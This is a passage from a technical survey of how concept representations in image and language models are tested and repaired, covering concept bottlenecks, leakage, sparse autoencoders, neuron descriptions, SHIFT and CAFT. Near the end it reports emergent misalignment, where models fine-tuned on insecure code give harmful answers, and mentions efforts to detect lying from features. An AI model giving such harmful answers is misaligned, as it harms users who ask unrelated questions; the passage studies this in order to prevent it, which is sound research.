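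The alarm was fairly good at finding the pixels of missed people, with an AUC of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet. It was worse at finding whole pictures with a large missed area, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.70 respectively. One setting for EfficientDet caught at least 98% of these pictures, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct, but high recall is easy to achieve by raising many alarms. Fuzzy values worked slightly better than yes-or-no values. The attached classifiers were a weak point, since even the best ankle classifier had an IoU of only 0.21 with the labelled ankles.

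In the pictures with the strongest alarms, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding such cases to the training data.

The average truth of the rule was about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. But the rule is automatically true wherever there's no sign of a body part, which raises these averages. A proved rule can be automatically true as well. If the cut-off for "octagonal" in the earlier example were 1.6, no picture in the set would reach it, and the rule would hold regardless of the network's output. So the tester should also report how often a rule's condition is met.

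In October 2026, Dankworth, Schwalbe and two more co-authors published the first results of retraining on rule attacks. They trained traffic-sign classifiers on pictures in which a small coloured rectangle revealed the class, then retrained them on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. As a control, they tried reversed attacks, which make the rules more true. The table gives F1 scores on the original data.

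| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attacks | Rule attacks | Reversed rule attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| M3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Retraining greatly reduced the harm from the shortcut in four of the networks, but the rules contributed little. Even retraining on reversed attacks produced almost all of the improvement, and the two-point advantage of rule attacks for ResNet-8 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison also lacks a network retrained only on clean pictures, and such retraining may account for much of the gain. Rule attacks gave less protection against ordinary attacks. The Vision Transformer scored 0.68 on attacked pictures after retraining on rule attacks, compared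 with 0.89 after retraining on ordinary attacks.

Dankworth and Schwalbe avoid using rule compliance as their main measure of success. A network that relies entirely on the coloured rectangle may never detect the concepts in a rule's condition, and would then comply perfectly.

### The gap that no proof closes

A proof about a concept applies only to a mathematical stand-in for it, such as *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≥ 1 or a direction derived from CLIP's captions. The human concept has no formula that a solver could use, so whether the stand-in matches what people mean by "octagonal" has to be tested empirically. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that training on human labels doesn't guarantee a match either.

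Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this and tested their stand-ins on photographs. Most of the expected comparisons for trucks held, but those involving "text" were unreliable even in CLIP. Their map to CLIP's space also explained only 79% of the variance.

An attacker can also exploit the gap. In the stop-sign example, *a*₁ + *a*₂ can fall as low as 0.8, so a small change to the picture might switch off the octagonal reading. The network could then miss the sign without violating the rule, because the rule applies only when the reading is on. To exclude this possibility, the tester would also have to prove that the reading stays on for every picture in the set.

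Suppose the tester proves that the network answers correctly for all the small changes considered around each of 300 independent photographs of stop signs. Testing alone couldn't establish this. For new photographs, though, the tester still has only the statistical bound of about 1% on its error rate.

Similar gaps appear in other kinds of verification. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify controllers that act on camera images. They replace the camera with a learned model of the images it would produce, so their proofs apply to the real system only as far as that model matches the camera. They resolved more than 80% of the possible states on a colour-image benchmark with no previously reported verification results. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*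 (2026) describes a solver that checks whether a model's diagnosis follows from its written findings, but not whether those findings match the scan.

Rule checks are only part of a safety case. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (Schwalbe, 2022) distinguishes poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic, and uses rule checks as evidence about the internal logic.

The University of Lübeck's Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI), which began in 2024 with German federal funding, aims to verify whether a network has learned rules such as "a head belongs to a person", correct specific errors inside the network, and build such knowledge in during training. Three doctoral projects approach this through the network's intermediate outputs, its internal structure, and combinations with classical planning algorithms or knowledge bases. Schwalbe,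 who has been a junior professor at Ulm University since April 2026, leads the group, and Dankworth is one of its doctoral students.

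## Networks trained with named concept units

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers decide what each unit should represent before training. Unit 1 might represent "curved beak" and unit 2 "red wing", and the training data include a label for each concept. A tester can therefore compute the match scores directly, without searching for a matching unit, but these networks still develop representation flaws.

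### Training and correcting a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the usual design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept encoder *g* turns a picture **x** into a list of concept values, typically probabilities between 0 and 1. A final classifier *f* then computes the answer from these values alone. For training both parts together, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the loss

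λ × *L*(concepts)[*g*(**x**), **c**] + *L*(answer)[*f*(*g*(**x**)), *y*],

where **c** is the list of concept labels and *y* is the correct answer. The first term penalises wrong concept values, the second penalises wrong answers, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Designers can also train the encoder first, on concept labels only, and then train the final classifier on either the encoder's predictions or the true labels. In both cases, mistakes in the answer never change the encoder.

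A person can intervene on a concept by correcting its value at prediction time. Suppose the final classifier answers "heron" when 2 × long legs + grey − 1.5 is positive. For a heron standing in deep water, the encoder outputs 0.1 for "long legs" and 0.9 for "grey", so the score is −0.4. If a birdwatcher changes "long legs" to 1, the score rises to 1.4 and the answer becomes "heron". Konforti and colleagues overwrite concept values in the same way to find groups of errors.

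### Right answers from wrong concepts

The exclusive-or of two binary concepts is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Inverting both doesn't change whether they differ, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) trained networks on the exclusive-or of handwritten zeros and ones, without labels for the digits. All 20 runs learned the task, but 11 had swapped the digits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested models on a four-bit version, and all of them did well on the task but got only 50% of the concepts right.

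Another wrong solution merges two concepts into one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its "red light" unit fires for both, the car still always stops when it should. But this becomes dangerous if the rule changes so that an emergency vehicle may pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the road. When there is a pedestrian, the network will output a red light and no pedestrian, and the vehicle will drive on.

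The final classifier can also be wrong in a way that hides the encoder's errors. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data includes even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. The network can learn to reduce each digit to 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but fails on every even–odd pair. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the usual remedies for such shortcuts often fail when the network must also learn the final classifier.

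Concept labels are the most direct remedy. One correctly labelled zero is enough to expose the swap in the exclusive-or network. But labels can't separate two concepts that always occur together in the labelled pictures, and they don't stop a unit from encoding information beyond its concept.

### Leakage

*Leakage* means that a concept's numerical value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose two bird species both have curved beaks, and the encoder outputs 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. Both values count as "present" at a cut-off of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. The final classifier can still distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.85. If a person sees the second bird's curved beak and correctly sets the value to 1, the network wrongly predicts the first species.

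Several groups described leakage in 2021. It happens because the concept loss rewards a representation for retaining all the information about a concept but doesn't require it to retain only that information, a distinction made in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage about the answer with

max(0, [*I*(predicted concept, answer) − *I*(true concept, answer)] / *H*(answer)),

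where *I* is mutual information and *H* is the uncertainty about the answer. In the beak example, if the two species are equally common, the true concept says nothing about which one is in the picture, while the predicted value settles it. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. A second score makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts, and rises when the value for one concept reveals too much about another.

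A model can have severe leakage even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should have changed nothing. The model with λ = 0.1 stayed at 100% accuracy, but the other fell to about 33%.

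They also found that leakage grew when λ was small and when concept values could take a wider range than probabilities. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because encoding the missing information then improves task performance more. Leakage also grew in seven of nine comparisons when the final classifier was linear but the true rule wasn't. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task properly.

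### How much of the accuracy comes from the concepts?

Most research on bottlenecks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The standard version has 112 concepts, and every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, even photographs in which the bird's legs are under water. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with each photograph's original annotations and found that they agree only 82% of the time. Bottleneck models reach about 95% accuracy on the species-level labels, so they must often be predicting what the species typically looks like instead of what the photograph shows.

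Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the true per-photograph annotations alone. The best was 37.5% accurate, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. This 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because only one annotator labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels leave out differences that a network can detect, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

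Part of it comes from *concept embedding models*, which give the final classifier a vector for each concept instead of a single number. For each picture and concept, the encoder produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's probability. A person who inspects the model sees only the probability. Saralajew and colleagues fitted new classifiers to these probabilities and compared their accuracy with the model's own. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.7% with species-level labels, and from 67.5% to 52.2% with per-photograph labels. Classifiers fitted to the hidden vectors recovered nearly all of the loss, so the extra information was in those vectors.

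### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

A "wing pattern" unit should depend on the wing. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues published heatmaps showing that such units depended on the whole bird. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes tests that change the image inside and outside the region relevant to a concept. On the CUB bird dataset, masking changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the mask covered that region.

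To find out how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues built networks that compute each concept score from a single small patch. They then fitted a linear classifier to the scores to test how well the scores identified the species.

| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
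| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species therefore seems to come from outside the patch that best shows the concept, though changing the network's design may have had other effects. Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the 43% comes from a network trained on species-level labels. The fairer comparison is with the same network trained on per-photograph labels, which reached only 25%.

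Small patches also show which part of the bird produced a score. With species-level labels, the strongest patch was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was using the head to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. This works because the head identifies the species, which determines all the labels. In effect, the network learns many correlated concepts as one. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

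Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model by blurring the body part relevant to a concept. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random region lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone reading the concept values would have had little sign that the blur had removed evidence the model was using.

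### Bottlenecks added to a trained network

Training a bottleneck from scratch requires concept labels for the task's own pictures. A *post-hoc* bottleneck avoids this requirement. Designers freeze a trained network and fit a layer that turns its activations into concept scores, using a separate labelled dataset or labels from a vision-language model. They then train a final classifier on the scores.

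Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random directions. On CUB and three other datasets, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more directions. Real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. Random directions can work because, with enough of them, the final classifier can recover everything the layer encoded. For example, if a layer outputs *a*₁ and *a*₂, two meaningless concepts could be *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *a*₁ − *a*₂. Half their sum is *a*₁ and half their difference is *a*₂.

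They then tested real concepts on a version of Nicolson and colleagues' Elements dataset in which each picture contained one object from one of 36 classes, so guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. To prevent the final classifier from compensating for bad concepts, they also replaced it with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained final classifier | Correct rule |
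|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
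| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts were nearly useless. Concept accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful the concepts are. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, often missed concepts that were present. These misses lower concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent from most pictures, but they are disastrous for a rule that needs every concept.

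The random errors did little harm because they only weaken a concept's signal, whereas systematic errors link the concept to something else, as when a labelling model marks a boat as present wherever it detects water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. This detects the problem but isn't reliable for choosing a labelling model. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three models but by far the worst result with the correct rule.

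Their check for unsuitable example pictures is more useful, and it needs no concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task's pictures. The more easily it separates them, the less the concept scores should be trusted on the task. On Elements, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. A comparison between CUB and Broden, a general collection of labelled concepts, gave a correlation above 0.85, but from only four combinations of datasets.

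### Repairs and their costs

**Binary concept values.** If the final classifier receives only 0 or 1 for each concept, it can't use the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage when they used binary values and trained the model's two parts separately. But such models are less accurate when the concepts don't cover the task. After they removed many of the concepts from CUB and from a set of skin-lesion pictures, a classifier given the correct values of the remaining concepts was about 84% accurate on each dataset, compared with nearly 100% before.

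Binary values also fail to help if the pattern of concepts identifies the class. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the probabilities of the concept embedding model trained on species-level labels, species accuracy barely changed, from 69.7% to 69.5%. With per-photograph labels, it fell from 52.2% to 38.8%.

**Better concept labels.** Labelling each picture separately weakens the barcode and makes training favour units that use the right body part. It takes much more work, and labels from a single annotator per picture contain many mistakes. Before relabelling, designers can train several classifiers on the true concept labels they already have, as Parisini and colleagues advise. If even a flexible classifier does poorly, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and a larger λ won't fix that.

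Labels can also specify where a concept should be. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes training losses that encourage each prediction to depend on the relevant region, without a hard limit on patch size. Saralajew and colleagues caution that such losses don't guarantee this dependence.

Designers can add a **side channel**, which gives the final classifier some extra, unnamed units so that the named ones don't have to carry the missing information. The network may then ignore the named concepts, and a tester can't detect this from leakage scores. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest leakage scores, close to zero, predicted the answer from the picture and not from its concepts. Testers should therefore also measure how much the answer changes when someone corrects the concepts, and how accurate the model is without the side channel.

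*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can't represent "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the model to give the right answer when all its concepts have their true values.

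This is a good argument against removing all leakage regardless of the consequences, but responding well to corrections is weaker evidence than it seems. Concept embedding models receive corrected concepts during training. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, such models had learned to put more information about the answer into whichever vector a correct intervention would select. The correction then improves the answer partly because it selects a vector with more information about the answer, regardless of what the concept means. That may be acceptable for a model that only has to be accurate and respond to corrections, but not when a doctor needs to know why the model gave its answer.

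**Feeding corrections back into an ordinary network.** Correcting a concept by hand fixes one prediction at a time. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a temporary bottleneck to change the original network's weights.

1. Find the classes that the network most often confuses with one another.
2. Have a language model list concepts for the dataset, and use CLIP to score how well they match visual concepts extracted from the network's hidden layer.
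3. Fit a linear classifier on these scores that imitates the network's outputs for the confused classes.
4. Find the concepts that most often lower the score of the correct class or raise that of a wrong one, and set their weights to zero.
5. Retrain the original network to match the edited classifier on the confused classes and its own old outputs on all the others.

Across five image datasets and several networks, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.64%, and the largest average gain was 1.03%. No one has to label concepts, but the network needs another round of training, and CLIP's systematic errors can enter through the concept scores.

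The method is also better suited to fixing confusions than to removing shortcuts, because it selects concepts that cause mistakes on the validation pictures. If band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions in both the training and validation pictures, relying on them raises validation accuracy, so the method is unlikely to select the band-aid concept. Someone would have to choose it by hand to remove the shortcut.

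## Testing and repairing concept features in language models

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes an activation vector for every token in every layer, so a unit gives one number per token instead of one per picture. Most methods for image classifiers still apply, but it is harder to say what a unit should respond to.

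A token's meaning can depend on words that come later in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". Information in these models flows only forwards, so every unit has the same activation at "bar" in both sentences. A tester who labels each "bar" by its meaning in the full sentence will record errors that no unit could avoid. Labels should depend only on the preceding text or apply to a whole passage. Labelling whole passages requires a rule for combining the activations, such as the maximum or the share of tokens on which the unit fires.

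Many important concepts also lack agreed labels. People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a band-aid, but whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what its writer knew and intended. If a tester uses false statements as examples of deception, the examples will include honest mistakes and fiction, and a unit that matches them perfectly may track falsehood rather than deception.

We can describe a unit in a language model by what triggers it or by what it makes the model write. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that fires on the objects of verbs and prepositions and makes "to" more likely as the next word. Someone might call it a grammar detector after seeing only its triggers, or a "to" unit after seeing only its effect.

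A sparse autoencoder (SAE) handles these two roles separately. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the directions that it adds up to rebuild the activation vector. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the encoder works like a filter and the decoder like a pattern, so the decoder's direction is the natural one for edits. To set a feature from its current value *z* to a new value α, they change the activation vector **a** to

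**a**′ = **a** + (α − *z*)**d**,

where **d** is the feature's decoder direction. Everything that the autoencoder failed to rebuild stays in place.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each description from texts that strongly activated the neuron. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the *simulation score*. About 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8.

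Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring neurons to see whether each fired on everything its description covered and nothing else. They had another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of texts for passages on which the neuron fired and checked whether they fitted its description.

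On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the texts that matched their descriptions, and 50% of the texts they fired on matched. The average F1 score was 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score did not predict the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because the sample included only high simulation scores, but it means that a tester can't use the score to tell which of the top-scoring descriptions are good.

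The choice of texts explains much of this. Five of the ten are the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other five are random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them well. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will reveal the mistake. As with image neurons, a sample chosen this way can fail to show that a label is too broad.

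Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, using sets of neurons with matching descriptions. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons, though number neurons did better.

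Neurons selected by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had much stronger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. No single neuron changed the answer in any task. This is good evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because a neuron can represent a concept that many others also represent.

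### Neurons with several meanings

A single description can't fit a neuron that responds to unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to describe each of the neuron's meanings separately.

1. One agent reads the texts that activate the neuron most and writes down every plausible trigger.
2. A second agent splits these drafts into single conditions, such as "fires on the # symbol in code comments".
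3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning.
4. A third agent rewrites each group's description up to five times. Each time it proposes eight versions, sees their simulation scores and keeps the best.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 in an early layer of Qwen. But the agent chooses descriptions using the same score that measures the improvement, and that score is used to compare them with the system's own first drafts. The results show that feedback helps, but they don't show that separate descriptions predict a neuron better than one good description would.

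NeuronScope found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other two models. These numbers are hard to interpret because the clustering program groups descriptions by wording. For example, one Llama neuron responds to the names of towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives it three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns in general. Each of these includes the one before it. An older method gives the neuron a single description, American towns often mentioned with a university, which seems at least as good.

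The clustering can also drop one of a neuron's meanings. The first draft descriptions of another neuron mentioned words such as "Calculate" as well as symbols in computer code. All six final descriptions are about code and omit calculation, the meaning least like the others.

By contrast, Cammarata's audit of the larger Qwen3-32B found one main meaning for most neuron poles. thezvi quotes his estimate that only about 7% have two. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, and Liu and colleagues examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. But much of the gap probably comes from the rules for deciding when two triggers count as one meaning. Before repairing a supposedly polysemantic neuron, a tester should check that its meanings can occur separately and that the unwanted meaning activates the neuron on its own.

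### Features that split or go silent

SAEs should reduce the mixing of concepts, but they introduce other flaws. One is *feature splitting*, where one concept is spread over several features. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they trained a larger autoencoder on the same model, three features replaced it. One fired mostly on the letters, one mostly on the digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text. All three may be accurate, but a tester who deletes one and finds that the model still recognises base64 could wrongly conclude that the deleted feature had no role.

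*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a feature that fired on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired on that word instead and also supplied the information that it begins with S.

The training objective rewards this. An SAE minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. Let **s** be the direction for "begins with S" and **t** be whatever else distinguishes the word "short", so the activation vector for "short" is **s** + **t**. If one feature represents **s** and another represents **t**, both must be active to reconstruct the vector, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the second feature's direction is **s** + **t** instead, it can reconstruct the vector alone, with a penalty of λ. The reconstruction is equally good, but the general "begins with S" feature is no longer active on "short".

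A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for words beginning with S can fail to activate on some of them, such as "short". The texts that most activate the feature won't reveal this gap, since they all contain words beginning with S. Deleting the feature also doesn't remove the model's information about the first letter of "short". To find such gaps, a tester can label a sample of words by whether they begin with S, take the difference between the two classes' average activations as a direction, and look for words that score high on that direction but don't activate the SAE feature.

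Features can also be too broad. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Different teams that trained SAEs on the same model got different features.

### Simple baselines and untrained networks

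An SAE takes a lot of computing to train, so it should do something that methods needing less computing can't. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they *steer* a model, which means making it write about the concept. For steering, GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the overall rating 0.

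Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Taking the difference of class averages was among the best methods for detection. SAE features weren't competitive on either task. The same seems to hold for harder concepts, since Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to detect lying with SAE features generally did no better than simpler methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were partly to blame. The benchmark used automatically written descriptions of features, so Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched features to tags using an F1 score that weights false alarms as if each tag appeared in one post in 1,000, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With these labels, SAE features in a Gemma 2 model steered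 almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still not as well as prompting.

This shows that good features exist, but it is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen filtered for features with a strong effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. A tester who starts with "deception" can't switch to another concept that has a better feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all, so better labels may not explain the whole difference from the published scores.

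Jørgensen and Hansen also think that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable when testing whether a feature encodes its concept, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to control the model, since a user can simply write the prompt.

A more basic check is to run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

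Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got features with interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the input word, so a feature that fires only on "bank" can be real even though the network hasn't learned it. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned in training. A tester can run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model and give weight only to results that the copy doesn't reproduce.

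### Deleting features from a classifier

Despite these weaknesses, SAE features can help a person find a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Marks and colleagues showed this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't indicate whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

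SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data. If a feature has activation *z*, setting it to zero changes the loss *m* by roughly −*z* × ∂*m*/∂*z*, and one backward pass gives this estimate for every feature. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that computes the gradient at ten points between *z* and zero.
2. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects, looking at the texts that activate each one and the words that become more or less likely without it.
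3. Set the features that have nothing to do with the task to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The first step selected 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier chose the job that the training data associated with the person's gender, so 50% means no connection. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

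| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

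The repaired classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Linear erasure would have needed gender labels that vary independently of profession to separate gender from profession. The further training used the same biased data and could have brought the shortcut back, but the classifier's predictions matched gender slightly less often afterward, probably because the 55 features remained deleted.

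Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even neurons chosen using gender labels worked much worse than SAE features. This is strong evidence for using SAE features over neurons in this model, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers now have better tools for describing neurons, and the comparison could turn out differently in a larger model.

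The method can fail if the autoencoder misses a shortcut or if the person reading its features doesn't recognise one. The SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and deleting features can't remove a shortcut that lies in this remainder. Gender is easy to recognise in a list of words, but someone reading the features of a medical or legal classifier might not know which ones are irrelevant. A large model could also have far more than 67 features to read.

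### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned a shortcut, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is meant to prevent a model from learning one. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced CAFT in 2025 and applied it to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

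The method first looks for directions that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. People then read texts that activate each direction and decide which directions to block. The method projects the chosen directions out of the activations at every step of fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model runs without the projection.

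A small example shows why this can have a lasting effect. Suppose a model's score for an answer is *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂, where *a*₁ measures the unwanted concept and *a*₂ the intended one, and both predict the right answer in the training data. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times the corresponding activation. CAFT sets *a*₁ to zero, so *w*₁ doesn't change and training can reduce the error only by changing *w*₂. When CAFT stops setting *a*₁ to zero after training, *a*₁ has the same influence on the score as before fine-tuning.

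By the same reasoning, CAFT blocks new reliance on a concept but doesn't remove reliance that the model already had. A real network has many layers and could also learn to represent the concept along directions that the projection doesn't cover.

When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the coding task. It also worked on two multiple-choice tasks whose training data contained a misleading cue. Casademunt and colleagues judged the repair by the models' answers to new questions, not by measuring activations along the blocked directions.

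CAFT needs no new training data and no labels for the unwanted behaviour, but someone has to identify which directions to block. This may mean fine-tuning the model once, seeing what goes wrong, and then fine-tuning it again with those directions blocked. The method suits cases where the bad generalisation has a recognisable cause and better data is hard to get.

### Translating activations into text

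Both SHIFT and CAFT require someone to interpret features one at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead uses a language model to describe a whole activation vector. One copy of the model turns the vector into a few paragraphs of text, and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. In experiments at Anthropic, the rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance, up from 30–40% at the start of this training.

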